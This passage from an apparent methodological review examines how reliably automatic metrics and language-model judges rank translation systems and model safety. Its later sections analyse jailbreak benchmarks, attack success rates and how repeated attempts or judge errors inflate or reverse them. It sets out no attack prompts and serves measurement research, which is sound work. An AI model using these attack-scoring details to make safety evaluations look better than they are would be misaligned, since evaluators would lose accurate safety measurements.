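The thresholds may also become outdated. On the 4,687 ToShip23 pairs from 2019 to 2021, CometKiwi agreed with people 84.3% of the time and BLEU 73.9%. On the 1,843 pairs from 2022 and 2023, the figures were 74.5% and 61.3%. Kocmi and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: newer systems may be closer in quality, the newer texts cover more subjects, and the instructions to raters had changed. If systems had only become closer, agreement at any given gap could stay the same, but harder texts or different raters could change it at every gap. Older pairs make up almost three-quarters of the data behind the table, so it may overstate how often people would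 agree with the metrics on newer systems.

Kocmi and colleagues lacked the data to check whether a gap of a given size means the same at every level of quality, for example whether a rise from 20 to 21 BLEU is as reliable as one from 60 to 61. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that it does. It compared alternative translations of the same source text and found metrics least sensitive to quality differences when the translations were good and similar to one another. That result concerns single texts, though, and averaging over a whole test set could offset some of the weakness.

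### Successive versions and unrelated systems

BLEU's reliability varied most with how the two systems were related. Some pairs in ToShip23 consist of a baseline and an improved version from the same team, and others consist of systems that different teams built independently. With a gap of 2 BLEU points, people agreed with the metric on about 90% of the pairs of successive versions, but on only about 55% of the pairs of unrelated systems, which is barely better than chance. The overall estimate of 77% is therefore too low for successive versions and too high for unrelated systems.

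Two versions of one system usually produce translations with mostly the same wording, so a difference in overlap with the reference probably comes from the changes between versions. Unrelated systems can word the same sentence in many acceptable ways, and these differences also affect the BLEU score. People also find unrelated systems harder to compare because they have to weigh different styles and kinds of error against each other, so some of the disagreement could come from less decisive human ratings. But CometKiwi's agreement with people was similar for both kinds of pair, which suggests that most of the problem lies with BLEU.

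The 90% figure may be too high, because much of ToShip23 dates from the period when the Microsoft team sent raters mainly the new versions that BLEU favoured. This selection probably does not explain all of the contrast with unrelated systems, because the contrast is so large, but it makes 90% a poor guide for a team that does not filter its models the same way.

Kocmi and colleagues concluded that nobody should use BLEU, chrF or similar metrics that match words or characters to compare unrelated systems. More generally, a threshold learned from successive versions of one system may be unreliable for comparing products from different companies, and a pooled threshold may be too strict for a developer checking an update to its own model.

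### Requiring a clear human preference

Kocmi and colleagues count it as agreement whenever people prefer the system with the better metric score, even by a tenth of a point. Lo, Knowles and Goutte (2023) use a stricter standard in *Beyond Correlation*, estimating how often a gap in metric scores comes with a difference in human ratings that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

They used WMT ratings from 2019 to 2022 and kept the pairs of systems for which people had rated both systems' translations of at least 250 sentences. For each pair, they tested whether the human ratings differed significantly. They then fitted the results with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting line that never falls as the gap grows. Unlike the S-shaped curve, this method does not assume a particular shape or starting point.

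When two systems differed by 2 BLEU points, their human scores differed significantly 56% of the time. This rose to 70% at 5 points and 91% at 10 points. Lo and colleagues put the cut-off for an 80% chance at 5.5 points, more than twice the 2.34 points that Kocmi and colleagues gave for 80% agreement.

The two numbers measure different things. Suppose people rate one system slightly higher than another, in the same direction as BLEU, but by too little to rule out chance. Kocmi and colleagues count that pair as agreement with BLEU, and Lo and colleagues do not. Lo and colleagues' cut-offs also depend on the number of ratings, since more ratings make small differences significant. But Kocmi and colleagues point out that Lo and colleagues did not penalise a metric when people significantly preferred the other system. A high probability in their results therefore means that people probably see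 a clear difference, but not necessarily that they agree with the metric about which system is better.

The BLEU cut-off for an 80% chance varied widely with the kind of comparison:

| Comparison | BLEU gap needed |
|---|---|
| All translations, 2019–2022 | 5.5 |
| Into English | 8.0 |
| Into 12 other languages, including German and Russian | 3.6 |
| Into Chinese or Japanese | 8.0 |
| News, 2022 | 10.0 |
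| Conversation, 2022 | 22.0 |
| Online shopping, 2022 | 23.0 |
| All translations, using MQM ratings | 12.9 |

Some of this variation is probably noise, because the figures for each kind of text come from a single year and wide gaps are rare. The rating method affected COMET-20 as well as BLEU. Switching from a 0-to-100 rating to MQM more than doubled BLEU's cut-off but lowered COMET-20's from 0.20 to 0.13. Changing how people rate translations can therefore make one metric look less sensitive and another more sensitive, though neither metric has changed. Lo and colleagues say more research is needed to explain the difference.

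### Translations by language models

Almost none of the systems in ToShip23 were large language models, and Kocmi and colleagues warned that metrics might behave differently on LLM translations. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) evaluated metrics on translations from GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models. Annotators rated the translations with MQM for English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Neural metrics trained on human ratings still performed well in this early test. xCOMET was in the leading group, and BLEU was near the bottom.

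In the WMT comparison a year later, CometKiwi put only 51.5% of system pairs in the same order as people did, averaged over 14 language pairs (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Kocmi and colleagues had recommended it as the main metric after it reached 81.5% on ToShip23. COMET-22 reached 70.1% in 2025, less than BLEU's 76.7%.

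One possible cause is that developers had used metrics like these to build their systems. Some train a system to earn a high metric score, and others have it generate several translations and use a metric to pick one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), published by the competition's organisers, had already warned that an automatic ranking might favour systems that use a metric to select their output. A score gap between two such systems can reflect better optimisation for the metric rather than better translation.

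Lavie and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on systems that were unlikely to have used metrics in training, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. They scored the metrics by soft pairwise accuracy, which extends pairwise accuracy to account for how statistically certain the metric and human rankings of each pair are. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, so it did better when language models made up more of the comparison. CometKiwi rose only from 0.526 to 0.551.

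Optimisation for metrics therefore explains part of COMET-22's poor result and little of CometKiwi's. The 2025 test also differed from earlier ones in that the organisers chose source texts that are hard to translate, used paragraphs instead of sentences, and added languages with little training data, such as Bhojpuri. Some systems produced the wrong dialect or script. Lavie and colleagues could not say which of these changes mattered most. A team relying on the 2024 table would have expected people to agree with a CometKiwi gap of 0.85 about 90% of the time, but on the 2025 test the metric ordered pairs hardly better than chance overall.

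### Language models as judges

Kocmi and colleagues left out metrics that use large language models because the best ones depended on private models, so other researchers could not reproduce their scores. An earlier paper, *GEMBA-MQM*, had tested such a metric on similar data. Its judge, built on GPT-3.5, agreed with people on 78.4% of 4,468 Microsoft system pairs, nearly as often as the trained metric CometKiwi (79.9%) and more often than BLEU (66.8%). The paper did not report how agreement changed with the size of the gap.

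Lavie and colleagues provide the closest equivalent to a threshold table for newer judges. They gave 12 language models the same prompt for rating translations, with no examples and no additional training. They pooled the 14 language pairs that had reference translations and used the method of Lo and colleagues to find the score gap at which there is an 80% chance that human ratings will differ significantly. The table below shows some of the results, with the COMET-22 and CometKiwi gaps again multiplied by 100.

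| Judge or metric | Overall pairwise accuracy | Gap for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.9% | 6.1 |
| Claude 4 | 83.9% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.2% | 1.9 |
| BLEU | 76.7% | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.1% | 0.37 |
| COMET-22 | 70.1% | 1.7 |
| CometKiwi | 51.5% | 4.8 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with people more often than any other judge or metric in the comparison, yet it needed one of the widest gaps. Llama 4 Maverick was considerably less accurate but needed a gap of only 0.37 points, one sixteenth of GPT-4.1's. The most likely reason is that GPT-4.1 spreads its ratings over more of the scale, so the gaps between its scores are larger. A low threshold therefore does not show that a judge is good, and one judge's threshold cannot be used for another, even when both receive the same prompt.

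BLEU's cut-off of 3.0 is lower than the 5.5 points that Lo and colleagues found, but this does not show that BLEU had improved, because the organisers had changed the rule for counting errors. They now considered the direction of the gap, and did not penalise a metric if people leaned the other way by an insignificant amount. The texts, languages and rating method also differed. Comparisons with the 2024 table are inexact too, because agreement there means only that people lean in the same direction as the metric. Even so, CometKiwi's figure is much larger in 2025. A gap of 0.53 points corresponded to 80% agreement in 2024, while a gap of 4.8 points corresponded to an 80% chance of a significant human difference in 2025.

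Judges have continued to improve. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, includes results from that year's WMT comparison for eight language directions. The best judge had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.924, and every judge that used a language model clearly outperformed chrF, COMET-22 and xCOMET. The highest accuracy in 2025 was 0.849, for a different set of languages. Both figures are averages over close and distant pairs of systems, so we can't tell from them how small a gap the new judges can resolve.

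Human ratings may soon limit how precisely anyone can measure how large a gap must be before people agree. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human annotators on detailed judgements of translation quality. On some tasks, the models agreed with the annotators as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but both levels of agreement were low. When researchers compare whole systems, averaging over many texts removes some of this disagreement. If two systems are nearly equal, however, even a better judge would not raise the measured agreement much above 50%.

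## Does a statistically significant gap mean that people would see it?

Researchers often evaluate a gap by its statistical significance instead of its size. If a gap is significant, the same automated judge would probably find a gap in the same direction on new prompts of the same kind. The significance test uses no human verdicts, so it can't show whether people would choose the same model. With enough prompts, even a gap too small for anyone to notice becomes significant.

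### What a significance test establishes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. A different sample would give slightly different scores. The standard error (SE) measures how much a score typically varies between samples. For a share p of harmful answers to n prompts, it is

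SE = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

If models A and B answer separate samples, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Dividing the gap by this number gives z. By convention, a gap is significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because two equally harmful models would produce such a value in only 5% of tests.

In the opening example, the judge marked 6% of A's answers and 4% of B's as harmful. The table shows how the result changes with the number of prompts.

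| Prompts per model | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | z | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.45 | −0.7 to 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.97 | 2.05 | 0.1 to 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.44 | 4.59 | 1.1 to 2.9 |

B is safer by the same amount in both tests, but the gap is significant with 1,000 prompts and not with 500. Even with 1,000 prompts, the gap might not be significant in a repeat test. If the true gap is exactly two points, B would score as safer in about 98% of new tests with 1,000 prompts per model, but the gap would be significant in only about 54% of them.

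A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the models are equally safe. To show that they are close enough, a developer can choose in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method, called equivalence testing. For example, a developer might decide that gaps under three points don't matter. With 500 prompts, the interval extends beyond three points, so the test is inconclusive. With 5,000, the interval lies entirely between zero and three, so the gap is significant but too small to matter. The developer could use an agreement table to choose the limit, which statistics alone can't determine.

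### Testing both models on the same prompts

Developers usually give both models the same prompts. If the models tend to fail on the same ones, an unusually hard sample raises both scores and has less effect on the gap. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the two results on each prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences. This is equivalent to

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

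where r is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. Miller calls the gain in precision "free", because results are usually positively correlated even for unrelated models.

When the judge gives only a yes or a no, the gap depends entirely on prompts where one model gives a harmful answer and the other does not. Suppose again that A gives 30 harmful answers and B gives 20, this time to the same 500 prompts:

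| Prompts where both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 0.89 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.63 | 3.19 |

The two scores are the same in every row, so a reader cannot tell from the published percentages alone whether the gap is significant. Miller asks developers to report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation along with the scores.

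### Why rare harms need many prompts

Before running a test, a developer can estimate how many prompts it needs. In a simplified form of Miller's formula,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect and V is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size δ. For separate samples, V is p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B).

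| True rates of harmful answers | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|
| 6% and 4% | 1,900 |
| 0.6% and 0.4% | 19,500 |
| 0.06% and 0.04% | 196,000 |

In every row, A is harmful 1.5 times as often as B, but each tenfold drop in the rates means that detecting the gap takes about ten times as many prompts. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number needed. If the models share failures as in the middle row of the earlier table, about 780 prompts are enough to detect a gap between 6% and 4%.

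When a model gives no harmful answers, the formula for the standard error wrongly gives zero, as if the result were certain. A model with no harmful answers to 500 prompts could still have a true rate of harmful answers as high as 0.6% (the upper 95% limit). Two models with perfect scores on a test of that size can therefore have a large relative difference in how often they produce a rare harm.

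### Error bars that are too small

These calculations assume that each prompt adds independent information. Many safety tests include several wordings of the same request, which breaks that assumption. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, made up of 100 requests in ten wordings each. If a model responds to all ten wordings of a request in the same way, the test provides only as much information as 100 prompts. The standard error is then about 3.2 times as large as the formula gives, and the z of 2.05 falls to 0.65.

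The remedy is to calculate a clustered standard error, which accounts for how much answers within a group rise and fall together. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one in results from Anthropic models on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that Messing (2026) found standard errors 40 to 60% too small in typical evaluation pipelines. Correcting an underestimate of that size would reduce a reported z of 2.05 to between 0.8 and 1.2.

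Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces the error from randomness in the model's output, but not the error from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, a second answer to each prompt cuts the variance by a third, and more answers can cut it by at most two-thirds in total. Repeated answers would help less in a safety test where most prompts either always or never produce harm. Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so a developer should average them for each prompt instead of counting them as new prompts.

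Multiple comparisons create another problem. If two equally safe models take tests in 12 independent hazard categories, the chance of at least one significant gap is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison a developer runs, including those left out of the published report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, would first require the strongest of the 12 results to reach a p-value of about 0.004 instead of 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally safe.)

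### Larger tests, same gap

Kocmi and colleagues showed the effect of test size with three pairs of translation systems from the 2023 WMT data. They drew 50 random test sets at each of several increasing sizes and calculated the CometKiwi gap and its p-value for each set. As the test sets grew, the average gap stayed roughly constant while the p-value kept falling. Individual gaps varied more when the test had fewer than 500 segments (sentences or short passages).

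For the largest test sets, the researchers had to repeat some segments. Repeated segments add no new information, so the lowest p-values show how sample size affects the calculation rather than what new text would have produced. The experiment also included no new human ratings. Still, the calculation shows that a researcher can make almost any real difference significant by lengthening the test.

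Human ratings from the following year's WMT data show that a statistically significant gap in scores can be much smaller than one that people would see. For English to German, a BLEU gap of 0.97 points had an 80% chance of being statistically significant, but the gap had to reach 5.4 points before the human ratings had the same chance of differing significantly. The two figures were much closer for Japanese to Chinese, at 0.89 and 1.4 points. As with the cut-offs of Lo and colleagues, more ratings would probably have lowered both thresholds for human ratings (5.4 and 1.4 points).

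Kocmi and colleagues still recommend significance tests, especially for small gaps. They want researchers to report the gap together with its significance and the estimated rate of human agreement. A two-point gap on 50 prompts can be the difference between three harmful answers and two, so a change in one answer could erase it. An agreement table based on large tests would show the same agreement rate for that gap as for a two-point gap on 5,000 prompts.

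The number of easy prompts in a test also affects the size of the gap more than its significance. If a developer adds 500 prompts on which neither model ever fails, the scores in the opening example fall to 3% and 2%. The gap halves, but z falls only from 1.45 to 1.43. This is one reason an agreement table applies only to the kind of test it was built from.

### When a biased score beats a small human study

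Wei and Jia measured how much random error and bias each contribute to the mistakes of automatic metrics, using 1,324 pairs of translation systems and 136 pairs of summarization systems. They defined the better system as the one that would have the higher average after unlimited human ratings, and simulated repeated studies by resampling the data. For each pair, the expected rate of disagreement between the metric and the recorded human choice is

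observed error = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

Noise is the chance that the recorded ratings put the wrong system ahead because there were too few ratings. Bias is 1 if the metric would still rank the wrong system higher with unlimited text, and 0 if it would rank the right one higher. Variance is the chance that a particular test set reverses the ranking the metric would give with unlimited text.

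The multipliers are needed because errors can cancel. If the metric's long-run choice is wrong, an unrepresentative test set may correct it by chance, so c₁ is −1 instead of +1. c₀ is close to 0 when the metric's choices are almost random. It is negative when the metric is usually wrong, because a mistake in the human ratings can then make the metric look right.

Averaged over all pairs, the results were:

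| Data and method | Observed error | Noise term | Bias | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, new sample of human ratings | 6.5% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.7% |
| Translation, BERTScore | 10.2% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Translation, BLEU | 14.1% | 0.8% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Summarization, ROUGE | 29.6% | −0.6% | 29.4% | 0.8% |

Unlimited test text and perfect human records would have reduced BLEU's error only from 14.1% to 12.7%. Almost all of the remaining error was bias, which a significance test cannot detect.

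A biased metric can still be more accurate than a small human study. In the translation data, BERTScore identified the better system as often as a study with 600 human ratings per system. When two systems are close, even a large study may not reliably show which is better. To detect a one-point difference on the 100-point scale with about 90% accuracy, researchers would need at least 10,000 ratings, even from an ideal rater who gave every translation exactly its average human score. The five best Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were less than three points apart.

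The same can happen with safety scores. Suppose a large human study would find harm in 6% of A's answers and 4% of B's. A small study of 100 answers from each model would, by chance, find A safer about a quarter of the time. Now suppose an automated judge grades 10,000 answers from each. If it halves the gap, to 5.5% against 4.5%, it will rate B as safer almost every time. If its bias reverses the gap, to 4.5% against 5.5%, it will rate A as safer almost every time, and the result will be just as highly significant.

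BERTScore showed a significant difference for over half of the pairs of translation systems whose human ratings did not differ significantly. Some of these differences may be real but too small for the human study to detect, and others may come from bias. In one case from 2020, most metrics did not match the human ratings for a pair of systems, but a second manual evaluation matched the metrics.

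Wei and Jia treat human ratings as unbiased but acknowledge that this standard can change. In an earlier WMT comparison, the ranking of systems changed when raters were asked about grammar instead of meaning.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy gives a metric full credit for choosing the same system as people, even if both choices were close to a coin toss. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues designed, takes confidence into account:

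SPA = average over all system pairs of (1 − |pʰ − pᵐ|)

Here pʰ is the one-sided p-value from the human ratings, and pᵐ is the one from the metric scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence for the first system in the pair, a value near 1 is strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 favours neither.

The p-values come from a paired permutation test. A computer randomly swaps or keeps the two models' results for each prompt, then recalculates the gap. It repeats this many times and counts how often the random gap is at least as large as the real one. If swapping often produces such a gap, the evidence for a difference is weak.

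Take the case above in which only A fails on 15 prompts and only B fails on 5. Swapping matters only on these 20 prompts, so the test is like tossing 20 coins and asking how often at least 15 land heads. The answer is 2.1%, so pᵐ is 0.02 in favour of B being safer. Suppose raters then grade the same answers and also find 20 prompts on which just one model fails. The credit for this pair depends on how those 20 divide:

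| Raters: only A fails, only B fails | pʰ | Credit under SPA | Credit under pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 5 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 12, 8 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 10, 10 | 0.59 | 0.43 | depends on the rule for ties |
| 8, 12 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0 |

In the second row, the judge and the raters both prefer B, but the judge loses some credit because it is much more certain than they are. It would also lose credit for being uncertain when the raters had a clear preference.

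Most translation comparisons no longer need a special rule for ties. When people cannot separate two systems, a metric earns full credit if its scores are equally inconclusive. For individual translations, where exact ties are common, WMT still gives metrics credit for predicting ties. *TASER* (2025), a paper on a translation judge, explains that the organisers also calibrate how close two of a metric's scores must be to count as a tie.

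SPA could give misleading results when harms are rare. If a judge finds no harmful answers from either model, every random swap gives a gap of zero, which counts as at least as large as the real gap of zero. The p-value is therefore 1, which SPA would treat as strong evidence for whichever model came second in the pair. Counting equal gaps as half would lower both this p-value and the 0.59 in the table to 0.5.

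SPA has advantages for ranking metrics. With 14 translation systems there are only 91 pairs, so different metrics often get the same pairwise accuracy. In one comparison, Thompson and colleagues found that 21 metrics had only 11 different pairwise accuracies, while each had a different SPA score. Across six sets of data, they found 31% more significant differences between metrics on average when they used SPA. SPA results also changed less when they removed some of the systems.

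WMT adopted SPA as its official measure for whole systems in 2024 and used it again in 2025. Lavie and colleagues compared it with ordinary pairwise accuracy on the 2025 data and found that the two gave almost the same scores, but SPA divided the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups and pairwise accuracy into 10. The 2026 results in *Hy-MT3* also use SPA. For that year's task of locating individual errors, WMT (2026) chose a separate measure based on how much the predicted and human-marked passages overlap.

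Like pairwise accuracy, SPA depends on which systems are in the comparison. In *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) show that metrics sensitive to meaning do best when translation systems differ mostly in how well they preserve meaning, while metrics sensitive to fluency have the advantage when the systems differ mostly in fluency. Their method lets researchers control this balance by giving some systems more weight. Similarly, if a set of models differed mainly in how often they helped with weapons, the comparison could favour a judge that was good at spotting that kind of harm.

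## How can a judge's mistakes shrink, create or reverse a gap?

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. If it makes each mistake at the same rate for two models, the gap between their scores shrinks but keeps its direction. If it makes either mistake more often for one model than for the other, it can show a gap where none exists or give the better score to the more harmful model. Adding prompts does not correct this bias.

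### From single mistakes to a score

Two rates describe a judge's mistakes relative to the chosen human reference. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of answers labeled harmful in the reference that the judge also marks as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of answers labeled harmless in the reference that the judge marks as harmful.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful answers and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. The model's score is therefore 18%, although its true rate of harm is 10%. If h is the true rate,

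expected score = TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. Epidemiologists use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The same formula can be written as

expected score = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × h

A perfectly safe model still gets a score equal to the FPR. If the judge does better than guessing, this is the lowest expected score for any model, so published scores can be used to check published error rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judge flagged 37.9% of the harmless answers in a human-labelled set. At that rate, no model could be expected to score below about 38%, yet the eight models tested averaged 11.1% on plain requests and 18.7% under attack.

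The judge must therefore have flagged a much smaller share of harmless answers in the benchmark than in the labelled set. This may be because the labelled answers were all responses to attacks and perhaps included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Error rates measured on one set of answers may not hold for another.

### Equal error rates shrink the gap

When the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both models, the floor cancels out in the subtraction:

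expected gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this result and points out that the multiplier is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, J is 0.8. True rates of 10% and 6% then become scores of 18% and 14.8%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2.

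A smaller gap is harder to tell from noise, and false positives add more noise. The earlier figure of about 1,900 prompts per model to detect a gap between 6% and 4% assumes a perfect judge. With this judge, the expected scores are 14.8% and 13.2%, and the same calculation gives about 7,400 prompts per model.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J instead of accuracy, the share of all answers that a judge grades correctly. When harm is rare, a judge can be accurate just by calling most answers harmless. In one of their cases, 8.3% of the answers were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless answers, while the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second was more accurate (90% against 85%), but the first had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49) and so would preserve more of a true gap.

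That advantage can disappear because J does not account for noise. The first judge shows a wider gap, but its extra false positives make the scores vary more. Detecting the gap between 6% and 4% would take about 15,600 prompts per model with the first judge and about 15,300 with the second.

Maple and colleagues grade a model by dividing its score by that of a reference model, partly to absorb errors that the judge makes on every model. But division, unlike subtraction, does not cancel the floor that false positives add to both scores. Suppose a model's true rate of harm is 12% and the reference model's is 4%. The ratio is 3, which would earn the lowest grade, "Poor". A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 would score the models at 19.6% and 13.2%, which lowers the ratio to 1.48 and raises the grade to "Good".

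### Unequal error rates create or reverse a gap

Suppose models A and B both give harmful answers to 5% of prompts, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from each. If it also wrongly flags 2% of A's harmless answers and 6% of B's, the expected scores are 6.4% for A and 10.2% for B. The 3.8-point gap comes entirely from the judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that such mistakes may explain an apparent improvement between models.

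The same error rates can reverse a real gap. Suppose the true rates are 6% for A and 4% for B, on 500 prompts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 30 | 20 |
| Harmful answers flagged (90%) | 27 | 18 |
| Harmless answers | 470 | 480 |
| Harmless answers flagged (2% and 6%) | 9.4 | 28.8 |
| Expected score | 7.3% | 9.4% |

B is safer, but A gets the better score. The judge correctly flags nine more harmful answers from A than from B, but it also wrongly flags about 19 more harmless answers from B than from A.

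False positives matter so much because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones. At a true rate of 5%, there are 19 harmless answers for every harmful one, so raising the FPR by one point adds 0.95 points to the score, while raising the TPR by one point adds only 0.05. An FPR just 1.8 points higher for B than for A would hide the gap between 6% and 4%. Missed harm alone would hide it if the judge caught 90% of B's harmful answers but only 61% of A's.

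Harm is often this rare in practice. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that each of seven models gave harmful answers to between 1.5% and 6.2% of prompts. If a judge had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, about 59% of its flags would be wrong for the safest of those models, and about 25% for the least safe.

A judge's FPR can differ between models because models behave safely in different ways. The classifier that flagged refusals for mentioning bombs would give a worse score to a model that names the danger when it refuses than to one that declines in a single sentence. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also note that attack success rates fall as answers get longer, plausibly because judges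 make different errors on long answers, and that some language models favour their own output when acting as judges.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judges' mistakes reversed one gap and largely created another in real data, although the judges were grading correctness instead of harm. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5.

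On mathematics questions, the two models were 0.3 points apart, but the judges put Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points. In all four comparisons, the 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The mathematics result is more worrying for a developer because the judges' J values for the two models differed by no more than chance could explain, so a check for unequal J would have given no clear warning.

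### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to. They illustrate the first with a hypothetical medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Nobody would accept the result as evidence for the new treatment, however many patients took part.

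Their main example of the second condition shows how a judge can seem equally good on two models and still create a gap. Each model gives harmful help with half of the requests, and the judge grades 80% of each model's answers correctly. The expected attack success rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | J | Expected attack success rate |
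|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Second model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The judge makes the same number of mistakes on each model, but it misses more harm from the first and raises more false alarms on the second. J is also the same, so the models have the same multiplier but different floors. If these error rates stayed the same, the measured gap would be 14 points whenever the models had the same true rate of harm. This is why a developer needs the judge's TPR and FPR on each model, and why Fiedler treats similar J values as necessary but not sufficient for assuming that a judge treats two models alike.

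Changing the judge has reversed the order of two models in published results. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Unless the judges applied different definitions of success, at least one had the order wrong, but the reversal does not show which.

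The prompts can also make a measurement invalid. One widely cited study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the company policy behind that category. Complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. If a judge counts every compliant answer as harmful, it will have a higher false positive rate on a model that answers innocent questions than on one that refuses them, so the more helpful model will look less safe.

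### One attempt against many

Comparing a rate for one attempt with a rate for many fails the first condition. Even when both models get the same number of attempts and the judge is perfect, that number can change which model looks safer. Suppose A always gives harmful help with 6% of requests and never with the rest, while B has a 4% chance of giving harmful help on each attempt at any request. With one attempt per request, the expected rates are 6% for A and 4% for B. With 50 attempts, if one harmful response is enough to count, A's rate is still 6%, but B's is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%.

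Both comparisons are valid, but the first applies to someone who asks once and the second to someone who keeps trying. A developer has to decide which kind of user the score should represent before choosing between A and B.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect with a Llama 2 chat model. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at each of many levels of output randomness. The average success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20%, except at the most random levels. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

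In a second experiment, they sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 requests with no attack and sampled 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The study that compiled these requests reported 31% for the same model with one answer per request, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but much of the best attack's apparent power may have come from repeated attempts.

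Repeated attempts also increase the effect of false positives. Suppose two models never give harmful answers, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the first model's answers and 2% of the second's. With one attempt, the gap is one point. If at least one flag in 100 attempts counts as a success and the errors are independent, the scores are 63% and 87%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that three automated judges gave the same score for single attempts but very different scores for repeated ones. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one answer to each request, all three judges gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 answers to each, a list of refusal phrases gave 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model with written criteria gave 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the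 rate at about 42%. Some of the rise was therefore probably real, but the refusal list also counted incoherent text as success.

The number of answers each attack can use can also affect comparisons between attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed one attack method up to 25 answers per request and another only one, the first succeeded on 64% of requests and the second on 32%. When they limited both to five answers, the rates were 16% and 66%. The change also gave the first method fewer starting points for its search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

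### What it costs to check the judge

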